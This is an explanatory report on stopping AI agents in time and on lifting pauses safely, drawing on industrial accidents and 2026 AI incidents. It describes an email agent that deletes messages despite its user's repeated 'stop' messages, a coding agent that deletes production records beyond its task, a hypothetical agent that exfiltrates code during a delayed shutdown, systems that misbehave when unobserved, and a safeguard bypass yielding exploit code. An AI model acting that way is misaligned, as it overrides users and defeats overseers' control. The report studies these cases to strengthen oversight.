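If a stop costs $5,000, as before, and there is a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous, the engineer can wait as long as the harm from a dangerous agent in the meantime would stay below $45,000. That allows 45 minutes at $1,000 of harm a minute, or three minutes at $15,000. If the evidence raises the chance to 50%, the limit at $15,000 a minute drops to 20 seconds.

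Reversibility matters because *h* counts only the harm that the company can't undo and the cost of undoing the rest. If the company can cheaply reverse nine tenths of the damage, the engineer can wait about ten times as long. This is a good reason to keep backups, which give the overseer time to think as well as a way to repair the table.

However, harm doesn't always build up steadily. If an agent is about to email the whole customer list to a stranger, that one email will do all the harm. An overseer who waits risks stopping the agent only after the email has gone out, when acting quickly helps very little.

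The formula also assumes that waiting will settle the question, and often it won't. An engineer who has learned nothing in three minutes can reasonably think that three more might be enough, and then think so again when those have passed. It would help to fix a limit in advance, such as a rule that the agent is paused if nobody can explain the deletions within three minutes. Where a pause disrupts little, it's better still to pause first and investigate afterwards, because the harm doesn't grow while the engineer reads the logs. The engineer does lose the chance to see what the agent would have done next, which would occasionally have settled the question.

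### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The software wasn't an AI agent, but it acted far faster than the people meant to control it. The timeline comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

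In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still held an old function. The new type of order switched that function on by accident. The function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was full, but Knight had moved the counting elsewhere years earlier, so the function kept sending orders.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that kind. If someone had read and understood one, there would have been plenty of time to fix the eighth server before it could trade.

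Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't show the limits it was meant to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market.

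In one attempt at a repair, staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers also went back to the old function, and orders they had been handling correctly now set off the same fault. In the overseer's table, this was a correction given when it should not have been. The mistake was understandable, since undoing the most recent change is usually a sensible thing to try.

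The orders stopped about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, the router had made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's staff seem to have spent most of those 45 minutes interpreting the problem and deciding what to do, although the SEC doesn't give a minute-by-minute account. They were trying to find the cause, which they needed for a repair, but they could have disconnected the router knowing only that it was trading wildly. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but had none.

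The loss averaged $170,000 a second, though the rate will have varied and the total depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares. If disconnecting the router would have cost $1 million in lost business, and staff saw only a 10% chance of a serious fault, then by the formula above they could have justified investigating for up to 53 seconds.

### The Uber test car, 2018

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

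| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down, towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system finds an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and starts a one-second wait, with no alert |
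| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The wait ends; an alert sounds and the system begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

Uber's system detected the pedestrian early but took 4.4 seconds to determine that she was in danger. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Faster sensors would have done little to shorten this delay, but keeping the record through each change might have shortened it a lot. Uber changed the software to do this after the crash.

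Uber deliberately added the one-second wait because, it told the NTSB, it feared false alarms in which the car would brake or swerve violently for no reason. That fear was reasonable, because a false stop in traffic can also hurt people. But the wait was the same length whether the system had ten seconds left or one. The police calculated how hard the car could have braked on that road. At that rate, stopping from 43 mph takes about 21 metres, a distance the car covers in about 1.1 seconds at that speed. In theory, then, the car could have stopped in time only if full braking had started within about a tenth of a second of the system recognising the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even without the wait the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

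An immediate alert would hardly have helped either. The operator took about a second to start steering after looking up, and by then there was no room left to stop. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The design therefore made operators responsible for exactly those emergencies in which they were bound to react too slowly. An attentive operator's real chance of preventing the collision was to see the pedestrian directly, well before the system recognised any danger.

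Uber's system was also not designed to brake at full force when braking could only soften a collision. That design treated a late stop as useless. The company later changed it so that the car brakes fully in those cases too. Similarly, stopping an agent too late to save some records may still save the rest.

### Stopping an email agent from a phone

In February 2026, the overseer of a real AI agent noticed a problem, understood it and told the agent to stop. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. By her account, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's working notes to make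 room, and it lost her instruction in the process.

The agent then began clearing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Screenshots show Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer it was running on. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 60 more actions in the two minutes between her first and last messages.

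The evidence is Yue's post and screenshots, and accounts of the damage differ. She wrote of watching the agent delete her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. If the agent only moved messages to Gmail's bin, she could normally have recovered them within 30 days. In that case, the stop would not count as too late under the definition used here, even though it came after the agent had moved the messages.

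Yue's stop commands were delayed in delivery, and the project's code suggests why. At the time, the software recognized a stop command only if the message was "/stop" or exactly one of six words, such as "stop" or "abort". OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* expanded that list a day or so later. Yue meant her three messages as shutdown commands, but none would have matched, and the software most likely passed them to the agent as ordinary chat instructions. A message containing only "stop" might have halted the agent.

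The next release recognises all three of her phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). That fixes this incident, but a user in a panic could type many other things, and "stop deleting my email" still isn't on the list in OpenClaw's *FAQ*. By default, messages that aren't on the list reach the agent at the next break between the model's steps. A setting can make any new message interrupt the run, which is safer, but then even "thanks, looks good" stops the work.

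The same page tells users to end a background process that the agent started by asking the agent to run a kill command. A user who has just lost control of the agent would have to rely on it to carry out the command. In June, an Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for a bug that made "/stop" do nothing while the software was compressing the agent's notes at a user's command. A company that relies on a stop command should test it while the agent is busy with each kind of work, because a test on an idle agent would have missed that bug.

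### Buying time

The deadline can be met by shortening the delay or by making the harm take longer to become permanent. Carlucci and colleagues propose that when an agent works faster than its overseers can follow, the system should slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

Slowing all of an agent's actions makes jobs take much longer. Suppose the company wants the agent to take no more than five actions before an engineer can stop it, and the engineer needs the 3 minutes 25 seconds shown in the table's third column. The agent may then act only once every 41 seconds, so a job of 900 actions that used to take half an hour now takes over ten hours. If only one action in 20 is a deletion, and the company slows down just those, the job takes about an hour. Neither version causes false stops, but both lengthen every run, including those where nothing goes wrong. The company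 also has to limit how much one action can do, because a single command can delete an entire database table.

Delaying irreversible actions is less disruptive, since there are few of them. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, so a job of 900 actions would contain about seven. The software could hold outgoing emails for five minutes, or mark records as deleted and erase them a week later. This again causes no false stops. But a message that a customer is waiting for arrives late, a record that someone has asked the company to erase stays longer, and the agent may have to wait until a held action goes through. The hold must also last longer than the overseer's delay. Five minutes is enough for the third column of the table, but in the first it would only postpone the harm.

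Automatic stops save the most time because they skip interpretation and authorisation, and a person decides afterwards whether to resume. Their main drawback is false stops. Anthropic's check for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. That rate is good for blocking single actions, but if each wrong block stopped the entire run, an agent that acts every two seconds would be falsely stopped about every eight minutes. If each stop cost $5,000, operators would switch the check off within a day.

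The trigger for an automatic stop should therefore be much stricter than the trigger for blocking one step. Good candidates are events that would almost never happen in a healthy run, such as more deletions in a minute than the task has batches for, or a report that contradicts the database log. Knight had a similar control, but only for certain strategies of one trading group. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if most of them went through that account, a connected limit would have tripped almost at once. It is harder to say whether it would also have tripped on ordinary busy mornings, since the account held trades from several sources.

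When a pause can take effect only between batches, as described for the coding agent's database, each false stop loses little work. The Uber car had no equally harmless way to stop, so choosing its threshold for automatic braking was harder than choosing a stopping threshold for most software.

The last option is to authorise shutdown in advance. The company writes down the conditions under which the engineer on duty may stop the agent without asking anyone. This saves the five minutes that approval takes in the table, but it also removes a second opinion that would have prevented some false stops. At $1,000 of permanent harm a minute, a five-minute delay costs $5,000, the same as one false stop, so asking for approval is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one false stop for every necessary stop it delays. At $10,000 a minute, it would have to prevent more than ten. A manager seems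 unlikely to be that much better at judging the logs than the engineer who is already reading them.

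## When a pause is lifted too early

An overseer can pause an agent in time and still fail by lifting the pause too early. Reduced permissions and extra review can also be lifted too early, since they protect the database only while they are in place. The duration column in the published tables is nearly blank, so the tables are little help in deciding when to end these measures.

These restrictions end in different ways. A paused agent starts again when someone presses "resume". Delete permission comes back when someone edits a policy, perhaps a colleague who needs the agent for another job and hasn't heard about the incident. Extra review can end without anyone deciding to end it. An engineer who promised to read every deletion for a month may be clicking "allow" without reading after a week, while the company's records still show the review as active.

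### Three mistakes

The most obvious mistake is to resume before anyone knows what caused the problem. Suppose the coding agent deletes 4,312 customer records, and the engineer pauses it, restores the records, sees nothing else wrong and presses "resume". Whatever caused the deletion is still there. Finding one cause isn't always enough. After the outage of July 2026, OpenAI's leaders repaired a service and let the evaluations resume without knowing about the agents' message channel.

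An engineer can also find the right cause but trust an untested fix. Say the agent mistook the live database for a test copy, so the engineer adds "this is the production database" to its instructions and resumes it. That may well work, but the agent's notes still contradict the new instruction. Before resuming the agent, it would be safer to test a copy of it with the same notes, the new instruction and a copy of the database from just before the fault. The engineer should repeat the test several times, because an agent can behave differently on identical input.

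The slowest way to lift a pause too early is to let the restriction lapse because nothing has gone wrong since it was imposed. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, taking that period as evidence that there is no danger when it may have been luck. Often someone also wants the safeguard gone because it is a burden or competitors manage without it.

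A few clean runs are weak evidence that a fix worked. If an agent strays outside its task in one run out of 50 and the fix did nothing, the next 20 runs would still all go well about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). An engineer who initially gave the fix a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 60% after 20 clean runs, and would need about 150 to reach 95%. Replaying the situation that triggered the original fault is much quicker, because an unrepaired agent should fail in it far more often than once in 50 runs.

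Clean runs under a restriction are even weaker evidence, because an agent without delete permission can't delete anything even if it tries. The engineer can learn more by counting the deletions that the agent attempted and the database refused. If there were several, the restriction is still needed.

Even the incident count may mislead when the agent is very capable. Perez, citing the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, notes that such a system may misbehave only when it expects not to be caught, so incidents could fall just because the risk has become harder to see. Barrett and colleagues recommend auditing the safeguards regularly and reviewing any change that could weaken them, so that at least someone has to decide that a restriction should end.

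### What the agent starts again with

Suppose the engineer pauses the coding agent just after it has deleted the 4,312 records, restores them from the backup and resumes the run with its context intact. The agent's notes still describe the database as a test copy and the records as leftovers that it has removed. When it checks the table and finds the records there, it infers from its notes that the deletion probably failed, so it deletes them again, perhaps with a more forceful command.

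The engineer could wipe the notes and start afresh, but then the agent would also lose its record of which batches it has converted. In KC and Budathoki's interruption experiment, successors without a record needed far more steps, which suggests that wiping the notes would add a lot of work. Editing the notes is a reasonable compromise, though one false belief can affect other parts of them. If the agent planned the rest of the job around working on a test copy, the engineer has to correct the plan as well as the sentence that names the database.

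A halted system also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, as Perez points out. For example, the agent may have scheduled a clean-up for 2 a.m. every night, and the pause may either let that job run or hold it until the agent resumes. If the job is held, resuming after three days could start three clean-ups at once. Before resuming the agent, the engineer should list these jobs and cancel any that are based on its mistake.

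Credentials also need checking, because a digital key issued before the pause may still carry the delete permission that the engineer has since removed. It is safer to revoke the old keys and issue new ones that cover only the work the agent is about to do. Approvals given before the pause should lapse too, because the database has changed since then.

A half-finished operation can be harmful even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose the pause arrived after the agent had sent a batch of converted records to the database but before it received confirmation. When it resumes, the agent can't tell whether the batch went through. If it sends the batch again, customers may appear twice, and if it skips the batch, they may be missing [H-3]. Programmers usually give each operation a unique number so that the database ignores a repeat.

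Other people have kept working during the pause. A colleague may have added a column to the table, or customers may have changed their addresses. An agent that writes back records it read before the pause would erase those changes [H-1]. It should reread the records before it writes anything, which takes a few minutes on most jobs.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 is the classic case of a safety action cut back too soon. Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, so the operators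 assumed the valve had closed.

About two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in some 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Less than three minutes later, an operator turned one pump off and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

The operator was relying on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. The level was rising, and he had been trained not to let the system fill completely. But the pressure was falling at the same time, and the two readings together indicated a leak. Steam soon formed in the cooling system and pushed water up into the tank, so the level kept rising while the reactor core lost water. The rising level seemed to confirm that he had been right.

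The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and the core suffered severe damage. If the operators had left the pumps running, they would have prevented that damage even with the valve open.

The operators had other clues. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve meant that the valve was open. The pipe reached 285°F, but a small leak had kept it close to 200°F for some time, so they were used to high readings. No one had told them that at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier and operators had also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power, so the consequences were minor.

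An engineer could similarly misread a coding agent's recovery. If the deletions stop, the agent may have corrected itself, or it may have run out of records to delete. The engineer could tell which by counting the rows left in the table. After the accident, US regulators told plants of this design to keep the emergency pumps on until temperature and pressure together showed that the water was well below boiling. A rule for restoring an agent's permissions could likewise require two readings to agree.

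### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

A pause can also end without anyone lifting it. On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to keep the air brakes pressurized. He tested the hand brakes with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so the test couldn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Investigators later calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes.

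The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters responded correctly by shutting down the engine. Air then leaked slowly out of the brakes. About an hour later the train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

The train stayed stopped only as long as an engine kept running. An agent's pause can likewise depend on a program that has to keep running. Suppose the pause exists only in the memory of the software that runs the agent. Like the firefighters, a colleague does nothing wrong by restarting the server that night to install an update, but the software then restarts every unfinished job, including the paused one.

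Perez describes a better arrangement in chemical plants, where a loss of power or signal commonly drives the process towards a safe state. An agent built this way would need a current permission to run, instead of an instruction to stay stopped. If the permission expires or the server restarts, the agent waits. A network fault will sometimes halt healthy runs, so the agent also needs safe points at which to stop. The company can test this easily by pausing an agent on a copy of the database, restarting the server and checking that the agent does not resume.

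### Two aircraft groundings

Aviation regulators sometimes publish conditions that must be met before a pause ends. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The main response to the first crash had been to remind pilots of an existing procedure. The crew in the second crash followed part of that procedure, but the aircraft still crashed.

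The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. The FAA then required new software that compared two sensors, acted only once per event and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, train pilots in a simulator and test-fly each stored aircraft before it carried passengers. The FAA had left much of the approval work to Boeing's employees before the crashes, but afterward it inspected each newly built MAX itself. European regulators ran their own tests and kept the MAX grounded for another two months.

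The Boeing 787 is a harder case for a rule that the cause must be found before a pause is lifted. The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013, after a battery caught fire on one parked aircraft and a battery on another overheated in flight. Flights resumed about three months later, though investigators still didn't know why the batteries had failed. Boeing had redesigned the battery to make a failure less likely to spread, and had put it in a steel box that vented smoke and gas out of the aircraft. In January 2014 a battery cell overheated on a parked 787, and the damage stayed inside the box.

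Resuming with the cause unknown can therefore be reasonable if the fix would contain the harm from every cause still on the list. For the coding agent, the nearest equivalent to the steel box is a database account that can't delete anything outside the customer table. It would protect the billing records whatever had caused the agent's error, but customer records would still be at risk.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

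The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a far larger pause. Both shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

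On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The Commerce Department then issued its order barring foreign nationals, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders can't check that evaluation.

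Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly every new release in the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but this result is a strong reply if the government was worried about that exploit, and a weaker one if it was worried that someone would soon find a wider bypass.

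At first, it was unclear what would end the pause. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls this standard unattainable. Taken literally, the standard would have kept the models offline indefinitely. By 16 June, the talks had reached an impasse.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but its few users had been vetted, so its restart was limited by who could use the model rather than by what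 it would do.

Perez calls the return sequenced and conditioned on evidence, which is partly true. The testing centre was independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, and its favourable verdict became public through Anthropic's account. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* observed that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials. The FAA's requirements for the 737 MAX are public, but the next AI company to face such an order would have to guess what officials would require. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report. For new techniques, Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit bypasses and announced a team to monitor reports around the clock.

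### When a pause lasts too long

The pause took Fable 5 offline for 19 days and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and it had drawbacks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered cyber defenders at international partners, some of the people meant to use Mythos 5 to make systems safer. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that such controls lead countries and companies to look for other suppliers. Customers who have switched may not come back when the pause ends, and the overseer has no control over the models they use instead.

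A long pause can also make a coding agent harder to restart. The table stays half converted [H-3], the agent's notes become more outdated, and after a week the company may overwrite the backup it needs to repair the table. Staff with a deadline may finish the conversion with a hurried script that nobody oversees.

One way to decide whether to extend a pause is to compare the cost of another day with the loss that day's investigation should prevent. Let *k* be the daily cost of the pause, *L* the loss if the fault recurs, and *d* the amount by which a day's investigation should reduce the chance of that. Another day is worthwhile if *dL* > *k*. With a loss of $500,000 and a pause that costs $2,000 a day, the investigation has to cut the chance of a repeat by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. That is easy on the first day, when the engineer is reading the logs. If nobody is investigating,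 *d* is zero, and the company is paying for a delay that won't make the restart any safer. It should then assign someone to investigate, or shut the run down and convert the table another way.

Loosening a restriction in steps often works better than keeping it or dropping it entirely. The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so Anthropic passed these to an older model that could still answer them. The company later narrowed a separate filter for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and checked that it still caught harmful requests before letting through more of the harmless ones.

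### Criteria for resuming

For the coding agent, these cases support four requirements. The engineer must not resume the agent until:

1. Someone has found why it deleted the records, or has contained every cause that remains plausible.
2. Someone who didn't write the fix has tested it by replaying the fault on a copy of the database.
3. The engineer has checked the agent's notes, queue, credentials and unfinished operations against the database as it is now.
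4. The agent's permissions and batch size are small enough that a repeat would do little damage, and someone is watching.

The second requirement is the hardest for a small company to meet, because the engineer who wrote the fix may be the only person who understands it. A colleague from another team can still run the replay and count the deletions, if the two of them first write down what would count as a failure. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away one bad result in ten.

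When restarting the agent, the engineer might limit it to batches of 50 records, check each batch against the database log, and allow full-sized batches after 20 clean ones. Twenty clean batches are weak evidence against a rare fault (see the arithmetic above), so the limit on what the agent can delete should stay in place much longer than the limit on batch size.

Some pauses don't need to meet all of these requirements. If the engineer finds within five minutes that the alert was wrong and the agent was working correctly, there is no fix to test, and only the third requirement matters. If a company demanded a day of tests after every pause, each false stop would last much longer, and its engineers would wait longer before pausing an agent.

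## Incentives and the authority to stop

An engineer who pauses the coding agent the night before a deadline will have to explain the pause in the morning, but if the agent was about to destroy customer records, the pause mainly benefits the customers and the company's owners. So the engineer may recognise the danger, have a working pause button, and still decide to watch a little longer. In Thomas's scheme, this is a wrong decision made despite good feedback. People who approve dangerous commands out of habit make the same kind of error, but this engineer is paying attention.

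### Who pays for a false stop

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is dangerous, *C* the cost of a false stop and *L* the loss that a justified stop prevents. Stopping the agent wastes *C* if it is healthy, which has probability 1 − *p*. Letting it run loses *L* if it is dangerous, which has probability *p*. Stopping is better on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

Here *L* is the loss a justified stop prevents, minus the cost of the stop. In the earlier rule, *p* > *C*/*L*, *L* was the whole loss. The two rules give the same answer.

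Suppose a false stop costs $10,000 and a justified one prevents a loss of $1 million. The company should want the agent stopped once the chance of danger passes about 1% (10,000/1,010,000). But if the engineer bears all of *C*, perhaps as a lost bonus, and only a share *s* of *L*, the engineer's own threshold is

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *sL*)

With *s* at 5%, the engineer's share of the loss is $50,000 and the threshold rises to about 17% (10,000/60,000). Between 1% and 17%, the company does better on average if the engineer stops the agent, but the engineer does better by letting it run. At 10%, the average cost of letting the agent run is $100,000 for the company and $5,000 for the engineer, while the average cost of stopping it is $9,000 for either.

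The gap arises because the two shares are unequal. An engineer who bore 5% of both would stop at the same 1% as the company. Most engineers also care what happens to customers, which has the same effect as a larger *s*. But a justified stop can look exactly like a false one, because people see the unfinished job and not the damage that the stop prevented.

### Pressure and dependence

Mylius describes how this could happen at an AI company. A team detects that an agent is trying to send code outside the company, but delays shutting it down because the agent is doing high-priority research and the team considers finishing the task under closer monitoring a "controlled risk". The security staff want a shutdown but can't enforce one against the research leaders, who underestimate how much more damage a leak would do than a delay. The agent gets the code out during the delay.

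The scenario is invented, so it can't show how often this happens. It is useful because its causes need different fixes. Better estimates of the damage would help leaders who had honestly misjudged it, but would do little for leaders whose bonuses depend on the research or for security staff who were right and got overruled. Closer monitoring, a tempting compromise because neither side has to concede, helps only if someone has the authority to stop the agent when monitoring finds a problem. Mylius adds that the episode sets a precedent that weakens the next request for a shutdown.

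Dependence on the agent can have a similar effect even without a rival or a deadline. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. The company may need the revenue, or a service may no longer run without the system. Powerful investors may resist, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project may find it hard to admit it has gone wrong.

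Some of this reluctance is justified. If a hospital can't admit patients without its AI system, *C* is high, and stopping at a 1% chance of danger could do more harm than good. The hospital then needs another way to admit patients. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption. This is expensive because staff have to practise work that the AI normally does. But a backup system won't correct a manager who underestimates *p* because they don't want to believe bad news, so someone with no stake in the project should make the estimate.

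### Riders and pilots

People sometimes fail to stop a machine even when they would lose little by stopping it. In the escalator accident that killed Steven McCluskey near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. According to the press reports Perez cites, two riders briefly tugged at him and then left.

Anyone there could have pressed the marked button in a few seconds. One likely explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person is less inclined to act because others could. But Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two who pulled at McCluskey evidently wanted to help, so they may not have thought of the button.

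Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that the campaign worked, especially after so much news coverage of the first. Still, reminding people takes little effort, and a company can do the same by having each engineer practise pausing an agent. It should also name one person to answer each alert, because if an alert goes to a channel of 30 engineers, each can reasonably assume that someone else is handling it.

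Pilots' failure to stop is harder to explain. When an aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing, the rules require the crew to break off the landing and go around for another attempt. Crews do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to aviation safety research cited by Perez. They are trained to go around, have the authority to do it, and will be on board if the landing goes wrong, so their *s* is as high as it could be.

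The most likely reason is that the landing usually ends safely anyway. In her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group breaks its own rule, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal practice. An engineer who has seen the coding agent touch the wrong table three times without lasting harm may start to treat the error as a quirk. The engineer's estimate of *p* in the formula then falls, even though the agent is as dangerous as before.

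Whole organisations can drift in this way. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues describe a company where exceptions to an agent's permissions pile up, staff retire monitoring rules that never fire, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers doesn't. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to get work done, so they loosen control together, and safeguards meant to back one another up start missing the same problems. The company could track the number and age of its permission exceptions and make each one expire unless someone renews it. People can start renewing exceptions automatically too, so someone has to review the total number of exceptions.

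### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas here the operator absorbs the blame and the system's reputation is protected. Perez raises the same concern about AI oversight and cites a study of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that the policies make algorithms look legitimate by adding a human check that people can't perform.

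Blame can sometimes help, because an engineer who expects to be blamed for a missed stop bears a larger share of *L*, which lowers the threshold for stopping. This works only if the engineer could have seen the danger and was free to act on it. If the logs were wrong, or a manager had forbidden pauses that night, punishing the engineer won't make the next one act sooner. It may make the next one hide near misses, and it lets whoever designed the logs or gave the order avoid fixing the problem.

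Companies may also punish overseers more for pausing an agent that was working properly than for failing to stop one that wasn't. Everyone knows within the hour who made the needless pause, whereas a missed stop may come to light weeks later, when it is unclear who was on duty and easy to blame the agent.

### Who may contract a deployment

Carlucci and colleagues tried to find out who holds the power to stop the AI. They combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company documents and current law into a description of one generic developer, then looked for the person or body responsible for each control action. A senior safety officer could expand a deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but they found nobody with the matching power to reduce one. The sources also mention an authority to pause, restrict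 or reroute the AI but don't specify who holds it.

This finding covers only public documents. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these powers internally without publishing them, and an on-call engineer may know exactly whom to call. But outsiders can't hold anyone to a duty without knowing who has it. The imbalance also poses a practical risk if it exists inside companies. Staff who wanted to expand would know who could approve it, while staff who wanted to contract would first have to find someone willing to take responsibility for the decision.

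### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

The largest body of evidence on whether anyone stops harmful AI is Perez's study of reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents from a May 2026 snapshot. Removing those in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%. Of the other 241, a company's own decision ended 76, an agency's order 58, a court order 41, and a platform or cloud provider 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, ended only 32.

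In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. These cases most resemble the engineer who sees the danger and waits. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked either the means or the authority. Perez classed the gap as technical if someone would have had to build the means to stop, and as legal if the means existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make someone else use it. Overall, 80% of the gaps were legal, but the share varied greatly.

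| Incidents where something was missing | Number | Share that were legal gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 143 | 90% |
| Harm from information, such as deepfakes | 286 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% |
| *By type of system:* | | |
| Not an agent | 538 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 59 | 58% |
| Agent | 35 | 14% |

For agents, then, the missing part was usually the technology. But the 30 technical gaps among agents involved 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. A car that can't recognise a lorry in time has little in common with a coding agent, which a company can normally cut off by revoking its password. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether to favour engineering or law for coding agents.

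The figure of 80% of cases without a stop also needs careful interpretation. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case is still coded as having no stop. Many of the harms in the 80% were over in seconds, before any overseer could have made a decision. Stops that prevented harm without attracting notice would also rarely appear in the database.

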